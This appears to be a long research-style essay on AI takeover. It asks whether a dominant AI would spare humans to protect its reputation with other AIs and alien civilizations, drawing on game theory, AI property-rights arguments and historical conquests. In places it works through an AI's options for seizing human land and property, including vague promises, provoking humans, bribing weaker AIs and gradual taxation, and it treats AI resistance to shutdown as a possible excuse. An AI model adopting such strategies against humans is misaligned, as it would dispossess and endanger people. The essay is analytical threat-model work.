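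An AI that has read arguments about its future reputation might treat humans well only for show, so a suspicious counterpart would discount its good conduct. Students who were themselves untrustworthy reacted in roughly this way. Of these students, 63% trusted a player they knew had been generous without expecting a reward, but only about 40% did when the generosity could have been strategic. That difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. If most counterparts are opportunists, they may be equally wary. Counterparts would learn more from what an AI did before it had thought about an audience, or while it was confident that it had none.

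### Helping without checking the price

People often trust someone who agrees to a favor at once more than someone who first asks how long it will take. *Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) explains this with an *envelope game* between two players who meet repeatedly. In each round, the first player receives a sealed envelope that shows how much she would gain by cheating, which is usually a little but sometimes a lot. She may look inside before she decides whether to cooperate. The second player sees whether she looked and what she did, then decides whether to continue the relationship.

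Take figures that fit the model. Cooperation earns the first player 1 a round, and there is a 90% chance of another round each time, so lasting cooperation is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 to her. Cheating pays 2 in nine rounds out of ten and 30 in the tenth. If she looks and finds 30, she will cheat, because 30 is more than the relationship is worth. If she can't look without ending the relationship, she has to compare 10 with the average temptation,

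0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 30 = 4.8,

and she does better to cooperate every time. The second player has reason to insist that she doesn't look if one betrayal would hurt him more than nine rounds of cooperation help him.

Hoffman and colleagues also simulated two populations in which strategies spread according to their success. They seeded the mix of strategies at random 10,000 times for 50 values of the reward for cooperating, running each simulation for 1,000 generations. Cooperation without looking emerged in some runs, but in others the first players always cheated and the second players nearly always left, an outcome that is stable whatever the payoffs. *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) applies the idea to partners who don't meet repeatedly, which suits great powers that seldom deal with one another.

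*Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people help without weighing the cost in order to appear trustworthy. In one experiment, participants chose whether to find out the exact cost of helping before they decided, and in the other, the researchers measured how long participants spent considering the cost. In both, people were more likely to help without calculating when others could observe how they made the decision. Those who helped this way were trusted more, and they proved more trustworthy in a later game.

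Attempts to repeat this have had mixed results. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues) reran 26 online experiments, including one by Jordan and colleagues. The effect did not reappear, even though the repeat had 1,826 participants and the original had 735. Only one result from each paper was tested, so this doesn't refute everything that Jordan and colleagues reported. A separate preregistered study, *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers* (Engeler and Raihani, 2024), again found that helpers who had not checked the cost to themselves were more trustworthy than those who had, but found only mixed evidence that observers trusted them more. Helpers who don't check the cost may therefore be more reliable, but it is doubtful that observers consistently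 notice.

An AI would have trouble sending this signal. Hoffman and colleagues assume that nobody can secretly look in the envelope. People give themselves away by hesitating or asking questions, but an AI could estimate the value of the Earth instantly and without any outward sign. A counterpart that saw only the surviving humans could not tell whether the AI had calculated what it would give up by sparing them.

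An AI that spares humans to protect its reputation has compared the deals it might lose with the value of what humans hold, which is equivalent to looking in the envelope before cooperating in the envelope game. A counterpart that knows this can expect the AI to assess it the same way. Hoffman and colleagues trace this worry to the biologist Robert Trivers, who in 1971 advised distrust of anyone who makes amends from "a calculating, self-serving motive." The reputational argument for sparing humans is therefore weaker if observers know it is why humans survived. But the AI could still find partners for modest deals, because in the game a calculating partner is acceptable when the largest temptation is worth less than the relationship, or when betrayal would do little harm.

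The same theory gives defenders of the argument a reason why one group would care how an agent treats another. Hoffman and colleagues imagine a politician who supports gay marriage only after it becomes popular. Women's rights activists distrust him too, even if he has always supported them, because he would probably abandon them when it suited him. The researchers suggest that people recoil for a similar reason from those who use others merely as means. They did not test these interpretations of the model, both of which concern human character. An AI might follow one fixed rule for agents that can retaliate and another for those that can't, in which case observers could not infer the first rule from its conduct under the second.

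### Other things a conquest might reveal

A counterpart might try to infer traits other than reliability, and conquest is better evidence about some traits than others.

| Trait | What conquest suggests | When a counterpart would care |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Little, unless the AI lied or broke a promise | When it must rely on the AI's word |
| Restraint | The AI takes what it can take safely | When a deal would leave the counterpart weak for a time |
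| Patience | Unclear, since the AI may have expected few later deals | When an exchange takes centuries |
| Ruthlessness | Harm to others does not stop the AI | When the AI makes a threat |
| Competence | The AI can plan and win, at least against humans | When choosing an ally or preparing for war |

Someone who shows no restraint can still be honest about it. In one version of Gambetta and Przepiorka's experiment, students could lie about how they had divided the £8. Of the 18 who told the truth, whether they had been mean or generous, 15 later proved trustworthy, while 18 of the 23 liars did not. An AI that openly admitted to conquering humans might therefore be a safer partner than one that concealed it. However, the students who had to decide whom to trust did not trust people who admitted to being mean any more than people who said nothing.

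Observers can credit an AI with restraint for sparing humans only if they know it could have won. Otherwise, the AI may have left humans in possession of the Earth because it was too weak to conquer them. An AI that wants that credit has a reason to make its strength obvious, which could frighten both the humans it spares and the counterparts it hopes to reassure.

### Why an AI might want to look ruthless

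Suppose the AI demands territory worth 3 to a counterpart, which would lose 8 if it refused and the AI attacked. If giving in would keep it safe, the counterpart gives in when it puts the chance of an attack above 3/8, or 37.5%. A conquest that raised its estimate from 20% to 60% would gain the AI 3. But the AI might also lose 2 on every sale that falls through because the conquest made buyers stop trusting it. If all its future meetings were demands or sales of these sizes, the conquest would benefit the AI overall as long as more than 40% were demands. Athenian envoys reasoned this way when they told the small island of Melos that sparing it would make Athens look weak.

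But conquering humans would be poor evidence of toughness, because a dominant AI could do it with few losses. The chain store frightens off rivals by fighting at a loss, which suggests that it will do so again. An AI that attacks humans at almost no risk shows only that it fights when the risk is low. A counterpart strong enough to inflict heavy losses could reasonably conclude that the AI would leave it alone.

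Threats also depend on trust. A counterpart gives in only if it believes that doing so will keep it safe, so the AI must appear willing both to attack those who refuse and to spare those who comply. If giving in lowers the chance of attack only from 60% to 50%, the counterpart reduces its expected loss by 0.8 but gives up 3, so it refuses. A reputation for breaking any agreement when it benefits the AI therefore makes extortion harder, as well as trade. Counterparts that expect an attack whatever they do would be better off spending their resources on weapons and allies.

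Harming others can make an agent look more cooperative. Engeler and Raihani discuss people who accept a loss to punish someone for cheating a third person. Observers may read this as a sign that the punisher is formidable or that the punisher supports cooperation. The second reading is most plausible when the punisher has no way to compensate the victim and gains nothing from punishing. An AI that conquered humans for their land would have an obvious selfish motive, so its conquest would make it look dangerous but not principled.

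### Broken promises and unprovoked attacks

An AI could attack humans after promising them peace, or without having promised them anything. Both attacks might do the same harm, but the first matters more to a counterpart deciding whether to accept the AI's word. For example, the counterpart might start out 30% confident that the AI is a promise-keeper rather than an opportunist. It might also think that 80% of promise-keepers would take land from humans they had promised nothing, that only 10% would break a promise to get it, and that 90% of opportunists would do either. Its confidence would then fall to about 28% after an attack without a promise, and to about 4.5% after an attack that broke one.

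These figures are based on the assumption that promise-keepers usually keep their word to the weak. An AI might instead keep agreements only with agents that can punish it. An observer would then learn no more from a broken promise to humans than from an attack on them. A counterpart that is strong now should still worry about such an AI if the counterpart might later become weaker. It would learn most from a promise that the AI kept long after humans could no longer enforce it, because fear of humans could not explain that.

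Humans might therefore make conquest more damaging to an AI's reputation by getting explicit promises from AIs while they still have something to offer in return. An AI that foresaw this could refuse to promise anything, or use wording vague enough to permit what it later planned. It could also argue that its promises did not count because humans had trained it to make them. Counterparts might accept that excuse, since an agent hardly gives its word freely if its makers would have altered it for refusing.

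Provocation could provide another excuse. If humans tried to shut the AI down, even a promise-keeper might fight back, so observers would learn less from the war itself than from what the AI did after winning. Self-defense could explain disarming humans, but not killing people who no longer posed a threat or keeping all their land. An opportunist could also provoke humans into attacking first, and a distant counterpart might be unable to tell who had started the war. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* finds that observers in a similar position, when unsure of someone's loyalty, may demand a costly display even from those who claim a legitimate excuse. A counterpart that adopted this rule would hold the conquest against the AI whether or not humans had attacked first.

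## Whether rival AIs would object to the taking of human property

A distant civilization might have to guess whether an AI had attacked humans without provocation, but rival AIs on Earth would have watched it happen. They might also own land, money and computers under the same laws as the humans. If so, seeing humans robbed would give them a reason for alarm regardless of the attacker's character, because the rules that protect their own property may have changed.

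*An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* (Miller et al., 2023), an open letter, warns a future AI that its rivals could trust it less if it robs humans. One reader, replying as an AI that wants only to make squiggles, asked why other unfriendly AIs would consider it less trustworthy in its dealings with them. A good answer has to explain why even AIs that don't care what happens to humans would trust it less.

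### Hanson's argument from shared law

In a 2009 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argued that people worried too much about what future robots would value and too little about the law they would live under. He wrote that someone choosing a country to retire to would look for people they liked, low prices and little risk of robbery, rather than survey the residents' values. Humans would be in much the same position once robots were vastly more capable than people, with few skills to sell but some savings to live on. Hanson expected those savings to be safe if robots kept the peace with humans by the same law that they used among themselves.

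Commenters objected that the robots might exterminate humans. Hanson answered the next day, in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, that most societies could already rob or kill their retirees but don't. Organizing such an attack is difficult, so the victims must own enough to make it worthwhile. A first success also makes the next attack easier to organize, so everyone who took part has more reason to fear becoming a victim. A group with many ties to the rest of society is especially hard to attack because its members hear about the plan early, retaliate against whoever proposed it and suggest other victims.

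Hanson is optimistic only if the robots gain power gradually and peacefully, obey the shared law at every step and stay well integrated with humans. He quotes his 1994 essay on uploads, which are computer copies of human minds. In it, he observed that violence is more common between groups that live apart, and advised against treating uploads as property.

### Secure property as a shared expectation

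Guive Assadi makes a similar argument in *The case for AI property rights* (last edited in January 2026). Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, describes the security of property as a *focal point*, a rule that everyone follows because they expect everyone else to. Driving on the right is a simple example, since drivers do it whether or not they care about each other.

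Assadi's main example is Alaska, where property outside federal ownership is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to take it, and they would easily win a war if Alaskans resisted. He thinks the biggest reason they don't is that owners everywhere would wonder who was next, and would stop working and investing. He expects AIs to reason the same way about humans, even if humans do no work and live on rents and dividends. An AI that wanted only paperclips could earn wages, invest them and buy paperclips, so it would lose if markets collapsed. Unlike Salib and Goldstein's argument, his doesn't depend on AIs wanting human labor.

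The argument applies only to AIs that own something. An AI that the law treats as a tool loses nothing when property is insecure, which is one reason Assadi wants AIs to have property rights.

How frightened would an AI have to be? Suppose humans own 5% of all wealth, and the AIs seize it and divide it in proportion to what each already has. An AI that owned 95 now owns 100. Let q be the added chance that it will later lose everything because of the precedent. It gains from the seizure only if

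(1 − q) × 100 > 95,

so q must be below 5%. If humans own 90% of all wealth, the AI's holdings rise from 10 to 100, and it gains unless q is above 90%. In general, an AI should object when the added risk is greater than the human share of wealth. Fighting and lost production would give it further reasons to object.

Rival AIs' fear of setting a precedent therefore protects humans best when humans own little. The most dangerous time is when humans still own most things but can no longer defend them. This may explain part of the disagreement between Assadi and his critics. Assadi expects AIs to acquire most property by earning and investing, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares imagine AIs being asked to accept that humans control almost everything on Earth. They compare this to a city that legally belongs mostly to mice, which make the big decisions by running across a board marked with options. They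 predict that the city's people would soon hold nearly all the power. The comparison is persuasive if humans own 90% of the world, but much less so if they own 5%.

### The farmer and the hen

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that there will be many AIs of similar strength, but in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* they argue that humans would be unsafe even if there were. Two AIs could agree to respect each other's property without agreeing that humans own anything. People don't consider a farmer a thief for taking eggs from his hens. An AI could likewise respect AI property and ignore human property without contradiction, and the AIs might be able to check this by inspecting one another's minds.

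The comparison to taking a hen's eggs is a good answer to anyone who thinks that robbing humans would reveal a thieving character. It is less effective against Assadi, whose AIs fear that the seizure would weaken the rule against taking property. Taking eggs sets no precedent because the hen never owned them, but in Assadi's scenario humans are already owners, and AIs have traded with them for decades. Seizing their property is more like a farmer taking eggs from his neighbor's barn, which is theft and will lead the other neighbors to lock their doors.

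Assadi also questions the comparison with animals, drawing on the writer Katja Grace's argument that people don't trade with ants mainly because they can't communicate with them. Ants could do useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, if they could understand an offer, as humans can.

In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), an episode of a podcast about AI risk, Daniel Filan suggested that advanced AIs might cooperate in ways that humans can't understand, just as ants can't understand a joint-stock company. Assadi replied that a man selling ice cream on a beach doesn't understand how Amazon works, and Amazon still doesn't take his property. He thinks people can take part in whatever forms of trade they do understand, provided that they and the stronger party started out in the same property system. But Amazon is subject to courts and a government that are stronger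 than it is and would punish it for robbing the man, whereas AIs would have to provide that enforcement themselves.

Filan then raised the case of pigs, which seem to understand something like a wish not to be killed. If fear of setting a bad example restrains the strong, people who expect to meet stronger AIs should hesitate to kill pigs. Assadi answered that pigs don't respect the lives of others either, and that most people have never considered how AIs might treat them. He accepted that reciprocity matters for humans too, and was not at all optimistic about humans' prospects if they kill AIs. But people who work on AI risk have thought about stronger successors, and Filan's impression is that most of them aren't vegetarians. If he is right, this suggests that agents can foresee being the weaker party without changing how they treat the weak, although one person's diet is unlikely to affect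 what AIs later do. Assadi's argument works only if AIs believe that their own conduct will affect what other AIs expect.

### Whether law depends on human feelings

Law may be stable today only because humans pity one another, in which case it could fail among machines. An early online reply to Hanson, by a writer who had at first doubted him, tries to separate pity from other causes of law's stability. It describes law as a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is attacked, so that anyone strong enough to rob the weak would face someone stronger.

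Two of the forces that hold such a group together don't depend on human feelings. They are the fear of being next and the difficulty of organizing a majority to turn on a minority without anyone warning the rest. Suppose all AIs are equally strong and each one that hears of a plot has a 1% chance of reporting it. Among three AIs, a plotter needs one recruit for a majority and has a 99% chance of keeping the secret. Among 101 AIs, it needs 50 recruits, and the chance falls to about 61%. Among 1,001 AIs, it needs 500, and the chance is below 1%. These figures hold only if the AIs decide independently. A thousand copies of one system working toward the same end might behave more like a single AI, in which case their number would offer no protection.

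Compassion and conformity may also lead people to support the law, and AIs might have neither. Hanson's retirees are therefore a poor test case, because people love their parents and expect to grow old themselves, whereas no AI will age into a human. The treatment of people whom few would mind robbing, such as criminals or hated minorities, is better evidence. The writer had not looked into it closely, but had the impression that such people usually fare much better than they would without law, even though majorities do steal from them under the guise of justice. Conformity could help preserve an existing rule, but it could also speed the rule's collapse once enough people have abandoned it.

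Assadi adds that secure property is not a human instinct. In many hunter-gatherer bands, a successful hunter has to hand over his kill to the group, and the others may ridicule, ostracize or murder him if he is too stingy. If modern property grew out of coordination instead of instinct, AIs could have it too. But such a rule protects only those whom the coordinating agents include, and AIs could leave humans out.

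### Three rules that could leave humans out

Assadi accepts that his argument fails if AIs can switch to another focal point and gain more than they lose. He considers three alternatives.

An AI stronger than all the others combined would not need anyone's consent to impose a rule that it owns everything, and there might be no rival left to object. In a world of many AIs with different strengths, though, every other AI would lose its property under that rule and so would have reason to resist. To impose the rule, one AI would have to pull ahead before the rest could unite against it.

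Assadi estimates how likely this is using a model of AIs improving their own software. In the model, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fizzles out if it is below 1. Assadi thinks it is about as likely as not that r has recently been above 1. But in a sudden burst of self-improvement, AIs would have to work with a fixed stock of chips and generate all their own data, so he puts the chance of such a burst at only 5–10%. He calls the underlying estimates extremely noisy. The other two rules don't require a burst.

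Under another rule, only agents with superhuman skill at coordination would own property. This rule would be hard to keep stable among AIs of widely differing ability, because the skill comes in degrees and can keep improving. An AI that qualifies this year might not qualify after the next advance. On AXRP, Assadi imagines three grades of AI, A, B and C, with A the weakest. If the C AIs rob humans for being bad at coordination, the A AIs have reason to worry, and so do the B AIs if a D grade may follow. The most capable AIs would have nothing to fear from the rule only once no further advance was possible. Filan expects the advances to run out eventually, but he thinks it would be a strange coincidence if humans were already at that point or just one step short of it.

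The remaining possibility is that every AI owns property and no human does. Yudkowsky and Soares have this rule in mind, and it is much more stable than a test of skill. Even the weakest AI qualifies, and will still qualify when it is obsolete. The online reply to Hanson identifies two dangers in such a clear boundary. Each AI will expect the others to join an attack on humans, so the attack will take less organizing. The attackers will also be less afraid of being attacked next, because robbing humans looks like a special case. Human societies have maintained such boundaries for generations, as when American slaveholders had secure property and the people they enslaved had none.

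Assadi replies that most natural dividing lines never lead to war. Future coalitions might mix humans with AIs, or set some AIs against others. He thinks the line between humans and AIs would become prominent if humans denied AIs all rights, since AIs would then share a grievance. However, AIs would share an opportunity to take human property even if they had no such grievance.

His better reply is that AIs couldn't be sure which rule they had adopted. A seizure of human property is consistent with the rule "humans can't own things", but also with the rule "owners who no longer produce anything can be robbed." An AI that expects to become obsolete and live on its savings would be ruined if the second rule applied. Suppose humans own 5% of all wealth. If the AI thinks there is a 10% chance that the second rule is the real one, its q is 10% and it should object to the seizure. If it puts the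 chance at 1%, it should join in.

An AI that could always be upgraded would have less reason to fear becoming obsolete. Assadi asks why humans couldn't be upgraded too. Filan expects that to be harder, because designers can build AIs to be upgradeable, while the brain didn't evolve to be. Uploads and people with partly artificial minds would blur the boundary between humans and AIs. An upload that didn't know whether other AIs would count it as human would have good reason to oppose a rule that only AIs can own property.

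Stronger AIs could also buy the weaker ones' support. Suppose strong AIs own 75% of all wealth, weak AIs own 20% and humans own 5%. If the weak AIs have a q of 10%, they will accept the seizure for a share x of the loot such that

0.9 × (20 + x) ≥ 20,

which means that x must be at least 2.2. The strong AIs can pay this and keep the other 2.8. If q is 30%, the weak AIs would need about 8.6, which is more than humans own, and no division of the loot would satisfy them. A mild worry about being next may therefore only raise the price of the weak AIs' cooperation.

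### What would decide the dispute

The speed of AI progress matters most, partly because it determines how much humans still own when AIs become able to defeat them. If AIs gain power over decades, they can accumulate property, and the human share may be small by the time conquest is easy. If they gain power in a few months, they could win while humans still own nearly everything. They would then have the most to gain from taking it and little property of their own to worry about. Assadi himself thinks expropriation is more likely if a powerful and clearly separate society of AIs suddenly encounters human society.

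Rival AIs also have more reason to object if they use the same institutions as humans. An AI that has lent money to a human landowner has an interest in what happens to the land, but this gives the human limited protection, because whoever seizes the land can take over the loan and keep up the payments. Human property is safer when it is hard to separate from AI property, for example in a fund with thousands of human and AI investors. Confiscating the human shares would mean altering the register that every AI investor relies on. If AIs kept their own registers, banks and courts, they could take human property without disrupting the institutions that protect theirs.

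Inequality among the AIs determines whether the weaker ones' objections matter. On AXRP, Assadi suggests that AIs too strong to be robbed might still fear something like a general strike, in which weaker AIs refuse to work for the same wages. Given the holdings above, strong AIs that took all the human property for themselves would go from 75 to 80. They would end up worse off than before if the strike reduced their new holdings by more than a sixteenth.

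Filan objected that the strong AIs could destroy the weaker ones as well and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Assadi answered that the weaker AIs might wreck the computers first. He added that small models may always be the cheapest way to do simple jobs, so the victors would end up building more of them. Both men were unsure how well guarded valuable computers would be. But Assadi conceded that property rights are not a good solution if one AI, or a well-coordinated group of them, can do everything it needs by itself. This concession applies to a dominant AI whose rivals have nothing it wants, so his argument is more useful against an AI that could defeat humanity but still depends on other AIs.

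Filan worried that if there were many AIs, each might have a small chance, say 0.5%, of robbing humans even when this was unwise, and that one robbery would leave the others with less reason to hold back. At that rate, the chance that at least one AI robs humans is about 10% with 20 independent AIs and 63% with 200. Assadi suggested that AIs might police one another to protect the system. They would have to punish the thief and return the property before other owners stopped expecting the rule against theft to hold.

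Even a well-policed system might protect humans only from open robbery. Property law varies greatly between countries and periods, and Assadi notes that economies work under many versions of it. AIs that controlled the legislature could tax idle land or force its sale at a low price without breaking any rule that a working AI depends on. A yearly tax that exceeded the earnings on human property by 2% of its value would halve that property in about 35 years. AIs nearing obsolescence might object, but less strongly than to outright confiscation.

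## What human conquests did to the conquerors' later dealings

Strong states have often killed weaker peoples or taken their land while other states looked on, so history provides some evidence on whether onlookers hold conquest against a conqueror. The evidence is limited because we can't observe how others would have treated the same conqueror if it had spared its victims, and governments that held back to protect their reputation left no conquest to study. But the records show who behaved differently afterwards, and sometimes what the conqueror lost as a result.

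### Athens and Melos

In 416 BC Athens, which ruled an empire of tribute-paying Greek cities, sent 38 ships and about 3,400 soldiers against the small island of Melos. The Melians were colonists from Sparta, Athens' enemy, but had at first stayed out of the war between the two. Thucydides' *History of the Peloponnesian War* (Crawley's translation, 1914) gives the argument between the Athenian envoys and the island's leaders. The Melians warned that attacking them would turn every neutral city into an enemy, because each would conclude that Athens would one day attack it too. The envoys answered that neutrals on the mainland worried them little, because free cities would be slow to take precautions. They worried more that their own subjects would think Athens was afraid if it left Melos alone.

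Athens offered to let the Melians keep their land if they paid tribute. They refused, and after a siege the Athenians killed the men, sold the women and children into slavery and sent 500 colonists to live there.

Three years later Athens lost an army and a fleet in Sicily. Neutral cities now wanted to join the war against Athens, because they thought it would probably have attacked them next if it had won. The subject cities were keener to revolt than their strength justified. The Melians had been right that neutrals would fear Athens, and the envoys' policy had not kept the subjects loyal. But Thucydides describes both groups as turning on Athens after the defeat, when they expected a short war. The invasion of Sicily had also given the neutrals fresher evidence of Athenian ambition than Melos, so nobody can tell how much the massacre added to their fear.

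Distrust of Athens seems to have hurt it much more once it was weak than while it was strong. A dominant AI could likewise ignore the fears of weaker powers, unless it might later lose a war or meet a power as strong as itself.

Athens lost its last fleet in 405 BC. Xenophon reports in the *Hellenica* that nobody in the city slept the night the news arrived. The Athenians expected to suffer what they had done to the Melians and many other Greek peoples. Besieged and starving, they at first refused even to ask for peace, because they thought surrender would bring them the same fate. A conqueror that has destroyed those who surrendered to it may struggle to believe that anyone will show it mercy, and so may hold out when it would do better to settle. The models of reputation described earlier leave out this harm to the conqueror.

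Sparta then called a congress of Greek cities. Livius' *Xenophon on the surrender of Athens*, an annotated translation, estimates that it took at least two months to arrange and hold. Corinth and Thebes wanted Athens destroyed. The Spartans said that they would not enslave a city that had done so much for Greece when it was in greatest danger. They made Athens pull down its walls, surrender all but twelve ships and follow Sparta in war. Gratitude was probably not their only motive, since an obedient Athens would strengthen Sparta against Corinth and Thebes, which neither city wanted. Xenophon does not record anyone at the congress using Athens' treatment of Melos as an argument. Sparta's mercy was consistent with what the Athenian envoys had told the Melians, that a fallen empire has less to fear from a rival power than from its own subjects.

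Athenian prisoners received less mercy. After the battle, the Spartan admiral Lysander asked his allies what to do with the captured Athenians. According to Xenophon, the allies complained that the Athenians had voted to cut off the right hand of every man they took alive, and had thrown the crews of two captured ships overboard. They killed every Athenian prisoner except Adeimantus, who had opposed the vote in the Athenian assembly. The killings punished recent acts against the allies' own side, but the allies did judge Adeimantus by his own conduct. Lysander also gathered as many surviving Melians as he could find and returned them to their island.

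### How Athens found allies again

The Thebans changed sides within a year of asking for Athens to be destroyed. According to Livius, they grew suspicious of the Spartan occupation of the city and helped the exiled Athenian democrats. They had no new evidence that Athens was trustworthy, but Sparta had become the greater danger.

Other Greeks still remembered Melos decades later. In *Panegyricus*, a speech of about 380 BC that claims the leadership of Greece for Athens, Isocrates had to answer critics who brought up Melos and Scione, another city that Athens destroyed. He replied that both had been at war with Athens, that no loyal subject had met the same fate, and that other powers had been no gentler. He was still answering the charge some forty years later, in *Panathenaicus*. By then he no longer denied that Athens had done wrong, but said that the states his critics admired had laid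 waste more and greater cities. This defense makes sense only for a city whose competitors have similar records, because a listener who rejected Athens in favor of Sparta would still be choosing a conqueror.

Athens did rebuild an alliance, and the terms it had to offer survive in an inscription, translated by Attic Inscriptions Online as *Decree inviting states to join the Second Athenian League, 378/7 BC*. Each new ally would keep its own constitution, with no Athenian garrison or governor, and would pay no tribute. Athenians would give up whatever they owned in its territory and could no longer buy houses or land there or accept them as security for a loan. If an Athenian did, any ally could report it, and the allies' representatives would sell the property and give the informer half of the money. An Athenian who proposed repealing these terms would lose his civic rights and his property,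 and the Athenians and their allies together could sentence him to death or exile.

The members included Thebes and Hestiaia, whose people were among the victims on Xenophon's list. The record of conquest had therefore not kept Athens from finding allies, but Athens had to give up most of what it had once gained from empire and let others police the promise. The allies probably hoped to enforce these terms because Athens no longer outmatched them all. Humans dealing with a dominant AI would not be in that position, though the AI's equals could be. Most of the terms concern land, tribute and garrisons, and none deals separately with massacre. Cities that had lived under Athenian rule, or seen it nearby, wanted protection from dispossession at least as much as from death. If later counterparts of an AI felt the same, sparing human lives while taking human property would do little to reassure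 them.

### What American treaties came to demand

The Greek states of this period were often close enough in strength that a loser could recover. The United States, by contrast, gained a lasting advantage over the American Indian nations whose land it wanted, and it made treaties with them throughout its rise. According to Bunk's *Ely Parker's Ambivalent Legacy*, an essay on the end of treaty-making, nearly all observers agree that the United States broke its treaties. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this betrayal to the last round of a repeated game.

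The best data on the treaties' terms come from Arthur Spirling's *U.S. treaty making with American Indians* (2012). Spirling, a political scientist, digitized almost 600 treaties and similar agreements signed between 1784 and 1911, and used software to measure how similar their wording was. He found that the main differences between them fell along a single scale, from documents that required little of the tribes to harsh ones that made them give up land and resources. He could then track the average position on this scale from year to year.

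In his own summary, *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential* (2014), Spirling reports that treaty terms turned against the tribes in the 1820s, as the United States grew stronger and they grew weaker. He found little sign of a change in 1871, which historians had often treated as the turning point because Congress then took away the president's power to negotiate treaties with tribes. He concludes that institutional arrangements make little difference to the weaker party when the gap in power is overwhelming.

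Other histories fit this timing. *Indian Treaties Redux*, a review in Commonplace of Colin Calloway's history of the treaties, recounts that peoples such as the Iroquois still had great power in colonial America and pressed their own interests in negotiations. The Encyclopedia of the Great Plains describes early treaties as a practical choice for colonizers who could not defeat the tribes. After 1812 the balance of population shifted, and treaties became a way to get land, often through fraud and duress. *Reservations and Federal Power*, a chapter of *Becoming Nations Again*, connects the end of treaty-making to the growing strength of the federal government.

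These findings support Yudkowsky and Soares on one point, that the stronger side's restraint weakened as the weaker side lost the means to resist. They are less direct evidence about reputation. Spirling measured how harsh the treaties' terms were, which doesn't show whether the treaties were kept. His data also leave out any tribe that distrusted the government too much to sign anything.

### Whether broken treaties made later ones harder

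Other tribes did notice broken treaties. In the 1780s American settlers moved onto land that treaties had guaranteed to the tribes. According to *Governing the United States and Tribal Rights*, the government feared a war and sent General Josiah Harmar to evict the settlers, but more kept coming. The government had meant to keep its word in this case, but it failed, and the tribes still had to plan for the settlers who came. By 1786 ten nations and confederacies, among them the Cherokee, the Shawnee and the Haudenosaunee (the Iroquois), had formed an alliance called the United Indian Nations. Warriors from several of these nations defeated an American army led by Harmar in 1790 and another American army in 1791, before losing the decisive battle in 1794.

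Assadi makes a similar claim about Andrew Jackson, president from 1829 to 1837, whose government forced tribes that had treaties with it, including the Cherokees, off their land and into what is now Oklahoma. Jefferson had earlier encouraged tribes to take up modern farming, believing that they would then need much less land and could give up most of it without harm. Assadi thinks this policy worked well for many tribes, including the Cherokees. He argues that Jackson abandoned it out of racism and because the government lacked the police to keep white settlers out. Other tribes then found it much harder to take American offers seriously. This made the later Indian Wars worse, which hurt Americans considerably.

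The alliance of 1786 makes this mechanism believable, but Assadi does not measure the effect. Spirling's dates also complicate the argument, since treaty terms had already become harsher in the decade before the removals. After the removals, tribal distrust may have raised the price of land while American power pushed it down. Distrust could still have made wars longer, which treaty texts would not record. To measure the effect, a historian would need to compare tribes that knew about the removals with similar tribes that did not, and account for how badly the United States could hurt each tribe for refusing.

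The tribes' distrust could do little to hurt the United States in land negotiations, because a tribe that rejected a federal offer could not sell to a more honest buyer. American law barred private buyers from purchasing Indian land, and in 1823 the Supreme Court held that only the federal government could acquire it, by purchase or by just war.

In the sale from the earlier sections, a distrustful buyer who expected only 0.6 from paying stayed at home, which was worth 1. Now suppose that refusing invites an attack, and so is worth only 0.3. The buyer accepts even though it still distrusts the stronger side, so its distrust does the stronger side no harm.

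By this reasoning, an AI with a terrible record could still make deals with anyone it could threaten. It would lose deals only with counterparts safe enough to refuse, and the victims of American expansion were rarely that safe. American Indian magazine's *1871* counts about 368 treaties ratified between 1778 and 1868, so tribes were still signing treaties three decades after the removals.

The European states were the powers that could refuse to deal with the conquerors. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that countries which broke their word to Native Americans had "no spotless reputation to lose" in diplomacy. Rivals who already plan for betrayal change little when they hear about another betrayal. This explanation is plausible, but it relies on inferring from the broken treaties that the expected penalty was too small to prevent them. The penalty could still have been real, and nobody in this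 debate has shown how European governments judged American promises before and after the removals. An AI meeting a distant counterpart for the first time might have more to lose than these countries did, because the counterpart would have no settled opinion of it.

Yudkowsky and Soares also give counterexamples. Some Europeans mostly kept their agreements with tribes, and some of those tribes survive today. In eighteenth-century India, the British East India Company helped Mir Jafar, a military commander, become ruler of Bengal, and soon effectively ruled Bengal itself. Yet Assadi points out that some Indian royal houses kept their lands until 1948. Britain needed local rulers' cooperation to govern a huge population with few of its own people, so it had reasons to leave some rulers in place that had little to do with what distant observers thought. An AI with no use for human labor or administration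 would lack those reasons.

### Tasmania

Britain's position in nineteenth-century Tasmania was closer to a dominant AI's. Assadi calls the colonization of Tasmania the most plausible case he knows in which taking everything was clearly in the conqueror's interest. In his account, rising seas had cut the islanders off from Australia about 12,000 years earlier, and they had no authorities the colonists could negotiate with. The colonists killed many of them in a short war and sent the remaining few to a penal settlement, where most died. Descendants of the first Tasmanians live on the island today, but no independent Tasmanian nation survived to make or refuse a later agreement with Britain.

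The conquest of Tasmania removed the people with the best reason to react to it. In North America, other tribes could learn from what happened to the Cherokees and fight harder, but no such people remained on Tasmania. Any reputational cost had to come from elsewhere, and Assadi mentions none. His silence is weak evidence that there was none, because he was looking for cases where expropriation was profitable and does not trace how other peoples dealt with Britain afterwards.

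Assadi observes more broadly that conquerors, even the Mongols and the Spanish conquistadors, usually take less than everything, and that they tend to take more when they are much more sophisticated than the people they conquer. He finds this reassuring because he expects AIs to develop within human economies. But the pattern is a bad sign if an AI no longer needs those economies.

### What states lose by breaking alliances

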